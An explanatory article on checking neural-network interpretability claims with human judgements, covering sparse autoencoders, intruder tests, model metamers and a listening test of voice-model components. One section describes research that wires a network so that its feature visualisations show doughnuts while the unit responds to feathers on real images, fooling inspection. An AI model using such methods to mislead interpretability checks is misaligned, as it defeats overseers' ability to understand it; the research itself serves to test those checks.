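# Checking interpretability claims with listening tests and other human judgements

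## Interpretability claims and why people are asked to check them

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a recording, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. These layers produce long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person reading them. Interpretability research tries to connect these numbers with things people understand, and typically produces statements such as "this part of the network responds to whispering". Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in a way that a person can understand. By that definition, measuring the network alone cannot settle whether something is interpretable. People have to look or listen, so researchers run listening tests, image-sorting tasks and similar experiments with participants who never see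 the network's numbers.

### Components, activations and explanations

A component is any part of a network's internal representation that a researcher chooses to interpret. It may be one neuron (a single unit of the network), a direction (a fixed weighted mix of many neurons) or something another algorithm has extracted. A component's activation is a number for how strongly it responds to a given input. An explanation is whatever people receive to help them understand the component, such as examples, a verbal label, a highlighted region of an image or an audio extract.

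Qwen3-TTS is a text-to-speech model that imitates an unfamiliar speaker from a few seconds of recorded speech. In *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026) took the 1,024 numbers in one of its layers at each moment of speech and rewrote them as the activations of 4,096 components, with at most 96 active at once. To find out what a component responds to, they gave Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts audio, five clips with high activations and five contrasting clips, and asked it to name the acoustic property that best separated the two groups. One label was "Whispered or highly breathy, hushed speech".

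The image example concerns CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that one of CLIP's original neurons responds to things as different as cellphones and rulers, while a component extracted from the same layer responds to parrots. The obvious way to explain a neuron or component to people is to show them the pictures that activate it most.

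Both teams extracted their components with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active components out of many. If $v$ is the list of $d$ numbers at the chosen layer, the autoencoder computes

$$a=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}a+b.$$

The list $a$ holds the components' activations and is usually much longer than $v$. In the simplest version $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. The reconstruction $\hat v$ should come out close to $v$, and each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one component contributes when it is active. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset $b$ to make

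$$\|v-\hat v\|_2^2+\lambda\|a\|_1$$

small. The left-hand term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises activation as such, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. (Diwan and colleagues used a variant that keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations.) The motive is a hypothesis called superposition: networks may represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, in which case a sparse rewriting might pull the concepts apart again. Nothing in the formula concerns people, though. Whether anyone can hear or see what a given component responds to is still an open question when training ends.

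Some researchers doubt that the extra network is necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a set of components as the learned ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a judge model given written descriptions of neurons could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one language model have one main job (counting positive and negative activations separately), but adds that the figure depends on what counts as "one thing".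 The network's arithmetic does not determine whether two closely related idioms in different languages are one concept or two, for example, so even a count of "clean" neurons depends on human categories.

### What a claim contains

To say that a component of a voice model represents whispering is to make several claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

A claim about a component implies that the component exists, meaning that it is a stable feature of the network and not an accident of one training run. A computer can check this by comparing components across runs. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders from different random starting points on two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. They counted a component as recurring if another run contained a component that was active on largely the same inputs. More than half recurred,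 which suggests that those are stable but leaves the rest in doubt. Components from Whisper did not match components from HuBERT.

Whether the model uses the component is a causal question, so researchers change the activation while the model runs and measure the output. Diwan and colleagues took the two components most closely associated with a given property, added their directions during generation, and measured the resulting speech with software. Components that predicted an utterance's duration well barely changed it when amplified. At a later layer, components that predicted the spectral centroid (roughly, the brightness of a sound) poorly still raised it. Software can establish such effects, but listeners are needed to find out whether they are audible.

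Claims about what people can recognise need to be checked with people. Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *LISE* that a component can correlate with an acoustic measurement without anyone perceiving the difference. Their listeners sorted speakers by component with 83.9% accuracy.

Labelling a component adds a further claim, because clips can sound alike even when the label describes them wrongly. Diwan and colleagues tested labels for 100 components. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged whether a component's label matched each of ten clips, five with high activations and five contrasting ones. Workers were right 64.4% of the time for labels that had passed an automated screening by Gemini and 51.0% for labels that had failed it, where guessing gives 50%. The screening evidently picked out labels with some content, but workers still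 misjudged more than a third of the clips when using those labels.

### Forced choice and the intruder test

The 64.4% is meaningful only in comparison with the 50% expected from guessing. In a forced-choice task, participants must pick one of a fixed number of answers, which has the advantage that the score from guessing is known in advance. A question such as "does this label make sense to you?" has no comparable baseline.

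In an intruder test, participants must pick the item that does not belong with the others. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues developed the test in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) for topic models, which are statistical methods that find recurring themes in a collection of documents. Each topic assigns a probability to every word, and each document is a mixture of topics. Researchers had been comparing these models by how well they predicted unseen documents, and printing the most probable words from a few topics to show that the topics were meaningful.

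Chang and colleagues put the second habit to the test. Participants saw six words in random order: the five most probable words of one topic and an intruder. The intruder had a low probability in that topic but a high one in some other topic, so that it would not stand out merely by being rare. In *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow* most people readily pick *apple*. In *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire* they can only guess, and a guess is right one time in six. A topic's score, which Chang and colleagues call model precision, is the share of participants who find the planted word:

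$$\text{MP}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf 1(i_s=\omega),$$

where $S$ is the number of participants, $i_s$ the word that participant $s$ picks and $\omega$ the intruder. A companion task tested whether the topics fitted the documents. Participants read a title and a few opening sentences, then looked for the stray among four topics, three of which were the document's most probable ones.

The experiment covered three kinds of topic model with 50, 100 and 150 topics each, fitted to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight workers did each job. The correlated topic model was the strongest predictor overall. It ranked the words of unseen documents best in five of the six comparisons, though it had the highest likelihood in only three. It did worst in the tests with people, while latent Dirichlet allocation, an older and simpler model, had the best word-intrusion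 scores in most cases. Across all the models, those that predicted better tended to have lower precision.

Some of this may come from the task. The correlated model allows topics to be related, so Chang and colleagues suggest that its intruders may sometimes have come from a neighbouring topic and been hard to spot even when the topic was coherent. An intruder score always depends on the foil (the wrong item) as well as on the component. A low score can also mean that people agreed with each other and disagreed with the model. One topic's top words included *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*, and seven out of eight participants (87.5%) picked *taxis* as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic according to the model. Their score was therefore lower than the roughly one in six expected from guessing.

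The test can use clips or pictures instead of words. Diwan and colleagues hid one contrasting clip among ten that activated a component, and asked Gemini, not human listeners, to find it. Guessing would succeed 9% of the time. Gemini succeeded 43% of the time for the autoencoder's components and 25% for random directions in the same layer. The gap was much smaller when the task was to match clips to labels, with 63% for the components and 60% for the random directions. A label can therefore match its clips passably even when the clips don't have much in common.

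### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

The participants in the topic experiment didn't need the topics for any task. Doshi-Velez and Kim rank evaluations by how close they come to actual use. The highest rank is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do real work. For example, doctors diagnose patients using the system's explanations, and the researcher counts errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing how much these explanations help with how much explanations written by other people would. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence and is the most expensive.

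Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. In forward simulation, for example, participants receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim count the intruder test as a version of forward simulation, since the participant has to tell the model's true output from a corrupted one. They also list "binary forced choice", a term that can mislead, in which people choose the better of two explanations. This choice has no correct answer, so an even split means that people have no preference, and a lopsided one shows only which explanation they like.

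Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed quantity, such as sparsity, in place of human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of model or measure, and possibly also when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical.

The CLIP study checked its computed score against human judgement. The score is the average similarity between every pair of images, as measured by a separate image model, with each pair weighted by how strongly both images activate the component. Participants saw two sets of images and were asked which was more focused on a single concept. Across 1,000 questions and 71 participants, the majority answer agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 93.5% where the two scores were furthest apart and 55.7% where they differed by less than 0.1. The score is therefore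 a fair substitute for people when ranking a parrot component above a cellphone-and-ruler neuron, but not much better than chance at predicting their choice between two components of similar quality.

### How often researchers ask people

The most quoted figure is that 0.7% of explainable AI papers test their methods with people. It comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The team worked with a librarian to search titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of publications and preprints, for words such as "explainable" or "interpretable" next to "AI" or "machine learning", or for the abbreviation XAI. The search returned 18,254 papers. They kept the 253 in which "human", "user" or "end-user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each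 of these by hand and set 16 aside as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested their method with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

The 0.7% is better read as a lower bound than as an estimate, because nobody scored the other 18,001 papers. The query does not contain "user study", "participants" or "listening test", so it would have missed the abstract of *Reading Tea Leaves*, which uses the phrase "large-scale user studies". The search also excluded workshop papers and papers not in English. The total includes papers that make no claim about people, such as work that uses explanations for scientific discovery, though Suh and colleagues think these are a small minority. They argue that even a tenfold error would only raise the share to 7%.

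Other surveys have found higher proportions. Suh and colleagues cite one by Nauta and colleagues, in which one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences included an evaluation with users. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found user studies in 11%. A language model classified the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' in 88% of a small check of 25 answers. A more plausible estimate is therefore that between a tenth and a fifth of papers at the main conferences include user studies, though this does not account for the quality of those studies. In the 2026 survey, 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, which researchers can do without participants. Computer vision was the application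 in 46% of the papers, and speech or audio in fewer than 1%, so listening tests must be even rarer than user studies in general.

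## Distinct in the model versus verifiable by people

Researchers who do not run a listening test often support a claim of interpretability with a measurement on the network. The measurement may be sound, but it establishes a different property than a listening test does.

A component is distinct in the model if a measure computed on the model alone separates it from the other components. The measure can use the network's weights, activations and outputs, and any labels that came with the data. A component can be distinct by one measure and not by another, so a claim that a component is distinct needs to include the measure used.

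A component is verifiable by people if people without access to the model's numbers can tell above chance which inputs express it. Let $H_k$ be a set of inputs with high activations on component $k$, and $F_k$ a set of foils. A participant studies an explanation $E$, such as a few labelled clips, then hears a new clip that is equally likely to come from $H_k$ or $F_k$, and says which group it belongs to. The component is verifiable if

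$$P(\text{correct}\mid E,H_k,F_k)>\tfrac12 .$$

Whether a component passes depends on the listeners, the explanation and the foils. A true accuracy of only 55% is enough to pass, so the size of the score matters as well as the verdict.

### What the computed measures leave open

Two components are orthogonal if the cosine between their directions is zero. Training can push a whole set towards this by penalising $\|W^{\top}W-I\|_F^2$, where the columns of $W$ are the directions and $I$ is the identity matrix. But two random directions in a layer of 1,024 numbers are already nearly orthogonal, since their cosine is typically about 0.03 in size. Even exact orthogonality doesn't guarantee that people can hear a component. In a two-way test by Wu and colleagues, listeners were only 59.1% accurate on directions from principal component analysis, a standard method that yields exactly orthogonal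 ones.

Reconstruction error concerns all the components together. Researchers often report it as explained variance,

$$1-\frac{\mathbb E\|v-\hat v\|^2}{\mathbb E\|v-\mathbb E v\|^2},$$

which is 1 when the components reproduce the activations $v$ perfectly and 0 when they do no better than the average. A high value doesn't even guarantee that the components are the right ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, so that they could check what an autoencoder recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the four designs nevertheless recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%.

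A related measure is how much worse a classifier performs with the sparse components than with the original representation. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this measure to networks that compress sound, using accent identification as the task. It assumes that a small loss in performance suggests higher interpretability. A small loss shows that the accent information survived, but the information may be spread over many components, none of which anyone would hear as an accent.

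Sparsity is usually a count of how many components are active on each input. If a component is active on 1% of clips, those clips may still sound like an arbitrary selection. Saget, Dugué and colleagues (2026), in *Functionnally-grounded evaluation of dimensional interpretability in sparse speaker representations*, found sparsity and orthogonality to be comparable strategies for training interpretable voice representations. Their benchmark uses only computed metrics, however, so it cannot show whether either strategy helps a listener.

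Removing a component and measuring the loss in accuracy shows whether a task depends on it. The same test works on groups of components. Aparin and colleagues had to remove 19–27% of their components to erase a concept, which suggests that the concept was not confined to one of them. A component's importance to the model is a poor guide to whether people can hear it. Wu and colleagues selected the 35 of a rival method's 512 on-off dimensions whose removal most damaged speaker verification. Listeners sorted voices by those dimensions with 49.0% accuracy, no better than guessing.

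Clustering measures compare distances in an embedding space, where the model represents each input as a point. If $d_{\text{in}}$ is a clip's average distance from its own cluster and $d_{\text{out}}$ its average distance from the nearest other cluster, the silhouette score is

$$\frac{d_{\text{out}}-d_{\text{in}}}{\max(d_{\text{in}},d_{\text{out}})}.$$

A score near 1 means that the clusters are well separated in the model's representations, but recordings could form tight clusters because of a detail of the file encoding that nobody can hear.

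Computed measures can also disagree with each other. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) audited seven pretrained audio encoders by training sparse transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the next layer's representation instead of reconstructing the current one. The transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variance in the next layer. Yet in Whisper-S, one of the speech encoders, the audit found no routes between layers that were specific to a single class of sound. Across all the layer transitions, the correlation between explained variance and this specificity was only 0.123.

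CLAP-HTSAT, a model that relates audio to text, concentrated the evidence for a label in about eight components on average, while the speech encoders used broader sets of components with more mixed meanings. When Batra and colleagues corrupted the audio, Whisper-S's overall embedding kept its direction, but the components that mattered to the classifier stopped firing and its score dropped more than any other encoder's. Components can therefore be unstable even when the overall embedding is stable. The audit computes interpretability from whether components line up with labelled sound classes, so a listening test is still needed. CLAP-HTSAT is a promising candidate for one because eight components per label is a manageable number to play to listeners.

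### Four cases, with voices

Suppose one component of a voice model is active almost only on whispered speech, its direction is nearly orthogonal to those of the other components, and removing it makes the model worse at representing whispers. This component is distinct in the model. People can also verify it, because listeners who hear three whispered clips and three ordinary ones will sort new clips almost without error.

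Suppose a component switches on when a speaker's average pitch rises above 200 Hz. It is very distinct in the model because its activation is a clean step. To test it, a researcher plays sentences at 199 and 201 Hz that are otherwise alike, a difference of 1%. According to *Preferences for Very Low and Very High Voice Pitch in Humans*, earlier studies put the smallest pitch difference people can detect at 1–2% for synthetic vowels, 6% for spoken vowels and 7% for natural sentences. At 200 Hz, 7% is 14 Hz, so listeners will guess when the sentences are only 2 Hz apart, and they can't verify the component with these foils.

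The result changes if the clips are at 150 and 250 Hz. Everyone passes, but they have only told a low voice from a high one. They would have done equally well if the switch had been at 180 or 220 Hz, so distant foils can make a component verifiable without testing the exact claim about it.

The third combination is verifiable but not distinct. An algorithm might return two components with almost the same direction, both active on creaky voices. Listeners would pass a test on either, although the model contains only one thing. Listeners can also hear something consistent in a random direction if it happens to align partly with pitch or loudness. That may be why even random directions scored above chance in Diwan and colleagues' intruder test.

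In the remaining case, a component is neither distinct in the model nor verifiable by people. It might be active on some nasal vowels, a few recordings with traffic noise and one speaker's laugh, and not reappear when the researcher retrains the autoencoder from a different starting point. A failed listening test is unsurprising here, and the limits of human hearing aren't needed to explain it.

### Two components that sound the same

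The definition of verifiability compares a component with its foils. It doesn't address whether people can tell the component from other components, which matters for any method that presents its components as separate characteristics of a voice. Suppose two orthogonal components, $j$ and $k$, both have high activations for mostly female voices and low activations for mostly male voices. A listener who notices only the speaker's apparent sex will do well on the tests for both components.

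If a share $q$ of the high voices and a share $r$ of the foils sound female, and the test has equal numbers of each, the listener's expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\big(q+(1-r)\big).$$

With $q=0.95$ and $r=0.05$, the accuracy is 95%. If we replace the foils for $j$ with voices that are high on $k$, 95% of which also sound female, the accuracy falls to $\tfrac12(0.95+0.05)$, or 50%. Both high scores came from the same audible property, sounding female, and the listener can't tell $j$ from $k$.

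In a cross-component test, the researcher collects voices that are high on $j$ and low on $k$, and others that are high on $k$ and low on $j$, leaving out voices that are high on both because they have no right answer. Listeners hear labelled examples from each group and then sort new voices between them. A score above 50% means the components differ audibly, while a score at 50% means these listeners cannot hear the difference, even if the model separates the two groups perfectly.

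The problem is a realistic one. Jacquelin, Garnier and colleagues (2023) note that in speech models trained without labels, several dimensions often account for the variation of a single acoustic feature such as pitch. Participants in Wu and colleagues' experiment described one component as a "bright youthful female" voice and another as "young female, rapid tempo", and sorted voices by each with over 90% accuracy. The foils were always speakers with the lowest weights on the same component, so the scores don't establish whether anyone could tell the two apart. (The mention of tempo gives some hope that they could.)

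Testing every pair takes many trials, since 35 components make 595 pairs. One way to reduce the number is to test only components that participants describe in similar words. Another is to give listeners labelled examples of $m$ similar components and have them assign each new voice to one of them. Guessing would then give an expected accuracy of $1/m$, and the wrong answers show which components people confuse.

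### Inputs that match for the network but not for people

All these tests use natural recordings, which are a tiny fraction of the sounds a network could receive. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied artificial images and sounds that produce nearly the same activations in a network as natural ones. These are called model metamers, after metamers in colour vision, which are physically different lights that people cannot tell apart.

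To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded the activations $A$ that a natural image or sound produced at one stage of a network. They then fed in white noise, recorded its activations $A'$, and adjusted the noise in 24,000 steps to reduce

$$\frac{\|A-A'\|}{\|A\|},$$

without changing the network. They kept the result only if the activations matched better than those of a million random pairs of natural inputs, on three measures of similarity, and if the network also gave it the same label as the original. In networks of this kind each stage depends only on the stages before it, so a match at one stage carries through to all later ones.

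Participants then tried to recognise the metamers. In the image task, they saw a picture for 300 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories, such as "bear" and "truck", so chance accuracy was 6.25%. In the speech task, they heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 words, so chance accuracy was 0.13%. Feather and colleagues tested recognition because people can often hear differences between clips that are irrelevant to the word, and a network that has learned only to recognise words need not register those differences. In an earlier laboratory version, participants correctly recognised 88.8% of natural images and 86.3% of natural speech clips, and the online participants did about as well.

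People's recognition of metamers fell from stage to stage in all ten standard image networks and both speech networks. Recognition was close to chance for metamers from the latest stages of the image networks, and late-stage speech metamers sounded like noise. The main image experiments had 22 and 21 participants and the speech experiment had 20, but the effect was large and appeared in every network. Networks trained without category labels produced similar results. Adversarial training, in which a network learns to withstand tiny perturbations designed to mislead it, generally made metamers easier to recognise, but late-stage ones were still much harder to recognise than natural images and sounds.

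If a metamer reproduces all the activations at a stage, every component computed from that stage has nearly the same activation for the metamer as for the original. In a listening test on natural speech, people might confirm the label "the word *water*" for a component that is just as active on a burst of noise. The label would be correct for natural speech but wrong as a full description of what activates the component.

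Other networks also mostly failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, and their success closely tracked people's. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from quirks of individual networks rather than a general difference between machines and people. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-stage metamers of single networks are unrecognisable. It argues that matching several networks at once makes metamers more recognisable, because what the networks share is closer to what the task requires. *MAME*, a more recent method, uses people's perceptual judgements to guide the search for metamers.

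Passing the metamer test proves little by itself. As Feather and colleagues point out, a network that copied its input unchanged would pass, because its only metamers would be the originals. Failing is more informative. It shows that the representation is not enough to explain how people recognise things, although people may still have that representation.

### Recognisable but misleading

The opposite error is to see something recognisable and conclude that it shows what the network does. Feature visualisation makes this error easy, because it synthesises an image to activate a unit as strongly as possible, and the image often contains fur, feathers or wheels. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built a network for which such images are entirely misleading.

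They started with a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. They added a classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for synthetic visualisations, and wired up a new unit $A$. With a large constant $k$, the wiring amounts to

$$B=\max(0,\,D-kE),\quad C=\max(0,\,F-k(1-E)),\quad A=B+C.$$

For a natural image, $E=1$ suppresses $B$, so $A$ behaves like the feather unit. During visualisation, $E=0$ suppresses $C$, so the procedure produces a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues used this circuit to scramble the visualisations of a whole layer of an image classifier, and its accuracy on natural images fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. With a second method, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer of another network almost identical without changing that network's accuracy.

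Nobody is likely to sabotage a research model like this, so they also examined an ordinary one. They measured how closely the activations for a visualisation, for example of a cat, resembled those for photographs of cats. On their scale, 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The similarity was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, so the visualisation activates the cat unit largely by a different path from a photograph of a cat.

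Better pictures won't fully solve this. Let $f(x)$ be a unit's activation on input $x$. Suppose a viewer knows the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, and those two values, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. Always predicting the midpoint gives an error of at most $(f_{\max}-f_{\min})/2$. Geirhos and colleagues proved that without strong knowledge of the network, no other use of the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error. For any prediction method and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same visualisations for which the method is wrong by at least that much on some input. They recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network, not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

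The definition of verifiability gives some protection against this sabotage, because answers are scored against the unit's activations on real inputs. Participants who had seen the doughnut picture would wrongly pick doughnuts as the natural images that activate $A$. The sabotage succeeds only if the researcher checks nothing beyond whether people can recognise what is in the picture.

Even when people can recognise and verify a component, it may not be something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Another language model explained 100 components per autoencoder, then used each explanation to judge whether marked words in a text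 activate that component. In many settings, the scores were similar for the random and trained networks. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random numbers as input for each occurrence of a word, and the judge did little better than guess.

This is probably because language has a lot of sparse, recognisable structure, and a random network preserves some of it, so an autoencoder can find components such as "the word *because*". Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how widely each component's activation was spread over different words. In the trained networks the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, while in the random networks components tended to stay tied to one or a few words. They claim only that high average scores aren't evidence that autoencoders find something extra in trained networks.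 The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smaller models.

Korznikov and colleagues found something similar when they randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. Autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Language models were the judges in both studies, so we don't know how people would have scored the components. But the same reasoning applies to sound, because loudness and pitch are present in a recording before any network processes it, and a random network may well have components that follow them. Listeners could correctly confirm what such a component follows, but a researcher would still need a comparison with an untrained network to show that training had produced it.

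### Is an imperceptible component uninterpretable?

Wu and colleagues write that a dimension's meaning "is established when it corresponds to a recognizable auditory characteristic". It is tempting to turn this around and reject every component that listeners cannot recognise. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A component is interpretable only if people can understand what it responds to.
2. People can understand what a component of a voice model responds to only if they can recognise the relevant characteristic by ear.
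3. If they can recognise it by ear, they will score above chance in a fair listening test.
4. Listeners scored at chance in a fair test of this component.
5. So the component is not interpretable.

The argument is valid, and its first premise is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability. The second premise is weaker because the argument depends on a recognisable sound being necessary for meaning, whereas Wu and colleagues' sentence, taken literally, means only that it is sufficient.

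Medical images provide a counterexample from vision. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported a network that identifies a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye with an AUROC of 0.93. (The AUROC is the probability that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.) *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites psychophysical evidence that ophthalmologists cannot do this better than chance.

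They can measure it, however. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that combined measurements of blood vessels, the optic disc and colour intensity, and reached an AUROC of 0.779 in young adults. Women's eyes, for example, had higher green and blue intensities and a more oval disc. The networks may not rely on these measurements, but they show that people can understand a difference they can't see unaided. Similarly, a person would need only a pitch tracker and a graph to fully understand the component that switches at 200 Hz.

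Premises 3 and 4 raise a different problem, because perception varies between people and can improve. In *The Effect of Instrumental Timbre on Interval Discrimination*, musicians could detect pitch differences of 14.6 cents on average and non-musicians 44.1 cents, or about 0.8% and 2.6%. The thresholds in *Computer-based musical interval training program for Cochlear implant users* were 0.9% for people with no known hearing loss and 11.8% for implant users. *Speech perception is similar for musicians and non-musicians* cites a finding by Micheyl and colleagues that six to eight hours of practice brought non-musicians up to professional musicians' level. In the cochlear implant study, however, the average improvement in pitch discrimination after training was small and not statistically significant.

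People can also learn unfamiliar concepts from a model. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted new chess concepts from the game-playing system AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. The study shows that people can sometimes learn to recognise patterns they missed at first, but it is evidence about concepts rather than perception, because the grandmasters could see the pieces from the start.

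A defender of the argument can reply that "interpretable" should mean "interpretable by ear", at least for a method that promises listenable components. Premise 2 is then true by definition and the conclusion follows, but in a narrower form. If the test is large enough to detect modest skill, a chance-level score refutes the claim that listeners like these can recognise the component from this explanation against these foils. The component may still be distinct, the model may still use it, and an instrument may still be able to reveal what it responds to. To show that the difference is inaudible to everyone, the researcher would have to try more distant foils, more examples and trained listeners, and find that none of them helped.

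## A full listening test on the components of a voice model

In June 2026 Wu and colleagues published LISE (Listenable Interpretable Speaker Embeddings), a method that splits a voice model's representation into 35 components, and had people listen to examples of every one. This test produced the 83.9% accuracy mentioned earlier. Its details matter because participants could have reached that score either by hearing 35 different vocal characteristics or largely by telling men from women.

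### From an embedding to 35 weights

A speaker-verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. It turns each recording into a speaker embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, and accepts the pair if the similarity between the two embeddings is above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system reject more true matches and accept fewer false ones. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates are equal.

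Wu and colleagues used two existing models, x-vector (512 numbers per voice) and ECAPA-TDNN (192 numbers), and left both unchanged. They computed embeddings for 5,994 speakers from VoxCeleb2, a collection of over a million clips of celebrities on YouTube, and averaged each speaker's embeddings into one. LISE approximates an embedding $e$ by

$$e\approx\hat e=Wc,\qquad c\ge 0.$$

Each of the $K$ columns of $W$ is a component, and the list $c$ gives the voice's weight (its activation) on each. Training minimises

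$$\|e-\hat e\|_2^2+\lambda\|W^{\top}W-I\|_F^2$$

with $\lambda=0.05$. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the orthogonality penalty described earlier, which also pushes the components towards unit length.

Wu and colleagues want few components because people have few words for voices; they cite earlier vocabularies of 24 and 44 descriptors. They want continuous weights because most voices lie somewhere between "dark" and "bright". They forbid negative weights because these would let one component partly cancel another, making a high weight hard to interpret.

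The effect of that last rule is easy to work out if the columns $w_k$ of $W$ are exactly orthonormal. The reconstruction error is then

$$\|e-Wc\|^2=\|e\|^2+\sum_k\big(c_k^2-2c_k\,w_k^{\top}e\big),$$

and the best non-negative weight is $c_k=\max(0,\,w_k^{\top}e)$. In other words, the weight is the ordinary projection of the voice onto the component, with every negative value replaced by zero. A voice that points directly away from the component gets the same weight as one that is merely unrelated to it. LISE's components are only approximately orthogonal, so its weights will differ somewhat from this, but ties at zero are likely, and they affect which voices the participants heard.

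Wu and colleagues chose $K$ by trying every multiple of five from 5 to 50. The EER on x-vector fell rapidly until about 35 components and then levelled off, so they took 35 as the smallest number at which performance was stable. Because this criterion concerns only verification, it gives no reason to expect 35 audible characteristics. People might find 10 or 20 components easier to hear.

With 35 components, the EER rises from 2.30% to 3.08% on x-vector and from 1.80% to 2.10% on ECAPA-TDNN. Wu and colleagues call this negligible, though it means about a third more errors on x-vector and a sixth more on ECAPA-TDNN. An earlier method by Luu and colleagues, which used gender and nationality labels, did much worse, with an EER of 6.70% on x-vector. Training LISE on half the data raised its EER only slightly, to 3.23% on x-vector and 2.18% on ECAPA-TDNN, probably because the underlying models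 had already learned from the full collection.

### What the participants did

Wu and colleagues ranked the 5,994 speakers by their weight on each component. They labelled the three highest speakers "Type A" and the three lowest "Non-Type A", and used one clip from each of the six as a reference. The test candidates were the speakers ranked fourth to sixth from either end. Participants heard the six labelled clips, then two or three unlabelled candidates, and assigned each candidate to a group without a verbal description of the component. Remembering a particular voice didn't help, because the candidates and reference speakers were different people.

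Each participant made 95 judgements over the 35 components. If $x$ components had three candidates and $y$ had two, then

$$x+y=35,\qquad 3x+2y=95,$$

so $x=25$ and $y=10$. Three candidates cannot split evenly between two groups, which means that 25 of the 35 sets were lopsided. Wu and colleagues describe the candidates as balanced in equal proportions, but that can only hold approximately, over the test as a whole (48 against 47 at best).

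A participant who guesses at random still scores 50% on average. But one who leans towards answering "Type A" will do better on a component with two high candidates and one low one, so a component's score depends partly on its mix of high and low candidates. In a set with one high and one low candidate, a participant who guesses that the two must differ needs to recognise only one of them. Using four candidates per component, each drawn independently from the high or low end, would remove both problems. Using more voices would also help, because a component's score currently rests on at most six candidate speakers.

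Wu and colleagues ran the same procedure on two other methods. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most and allows negative weights. The other was a binary method from Ben-Amor's *Deep modeling based on voice attributes for explainable speaker recognition* (2024), which records whether each of 512 automatically discovered attributes is present in a voice.

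| | PCA | Binary attributes | LISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EER on x-vector (originally 2.30%) | 3.02% | 3.34% | 3.08% |
| EER on ECAPA-TDNN (originally 1.80%) | 3.28% | 2.50% | 2.10% |
| Overall listening accuracy | 59.1% | 49.0% | 83.9% |
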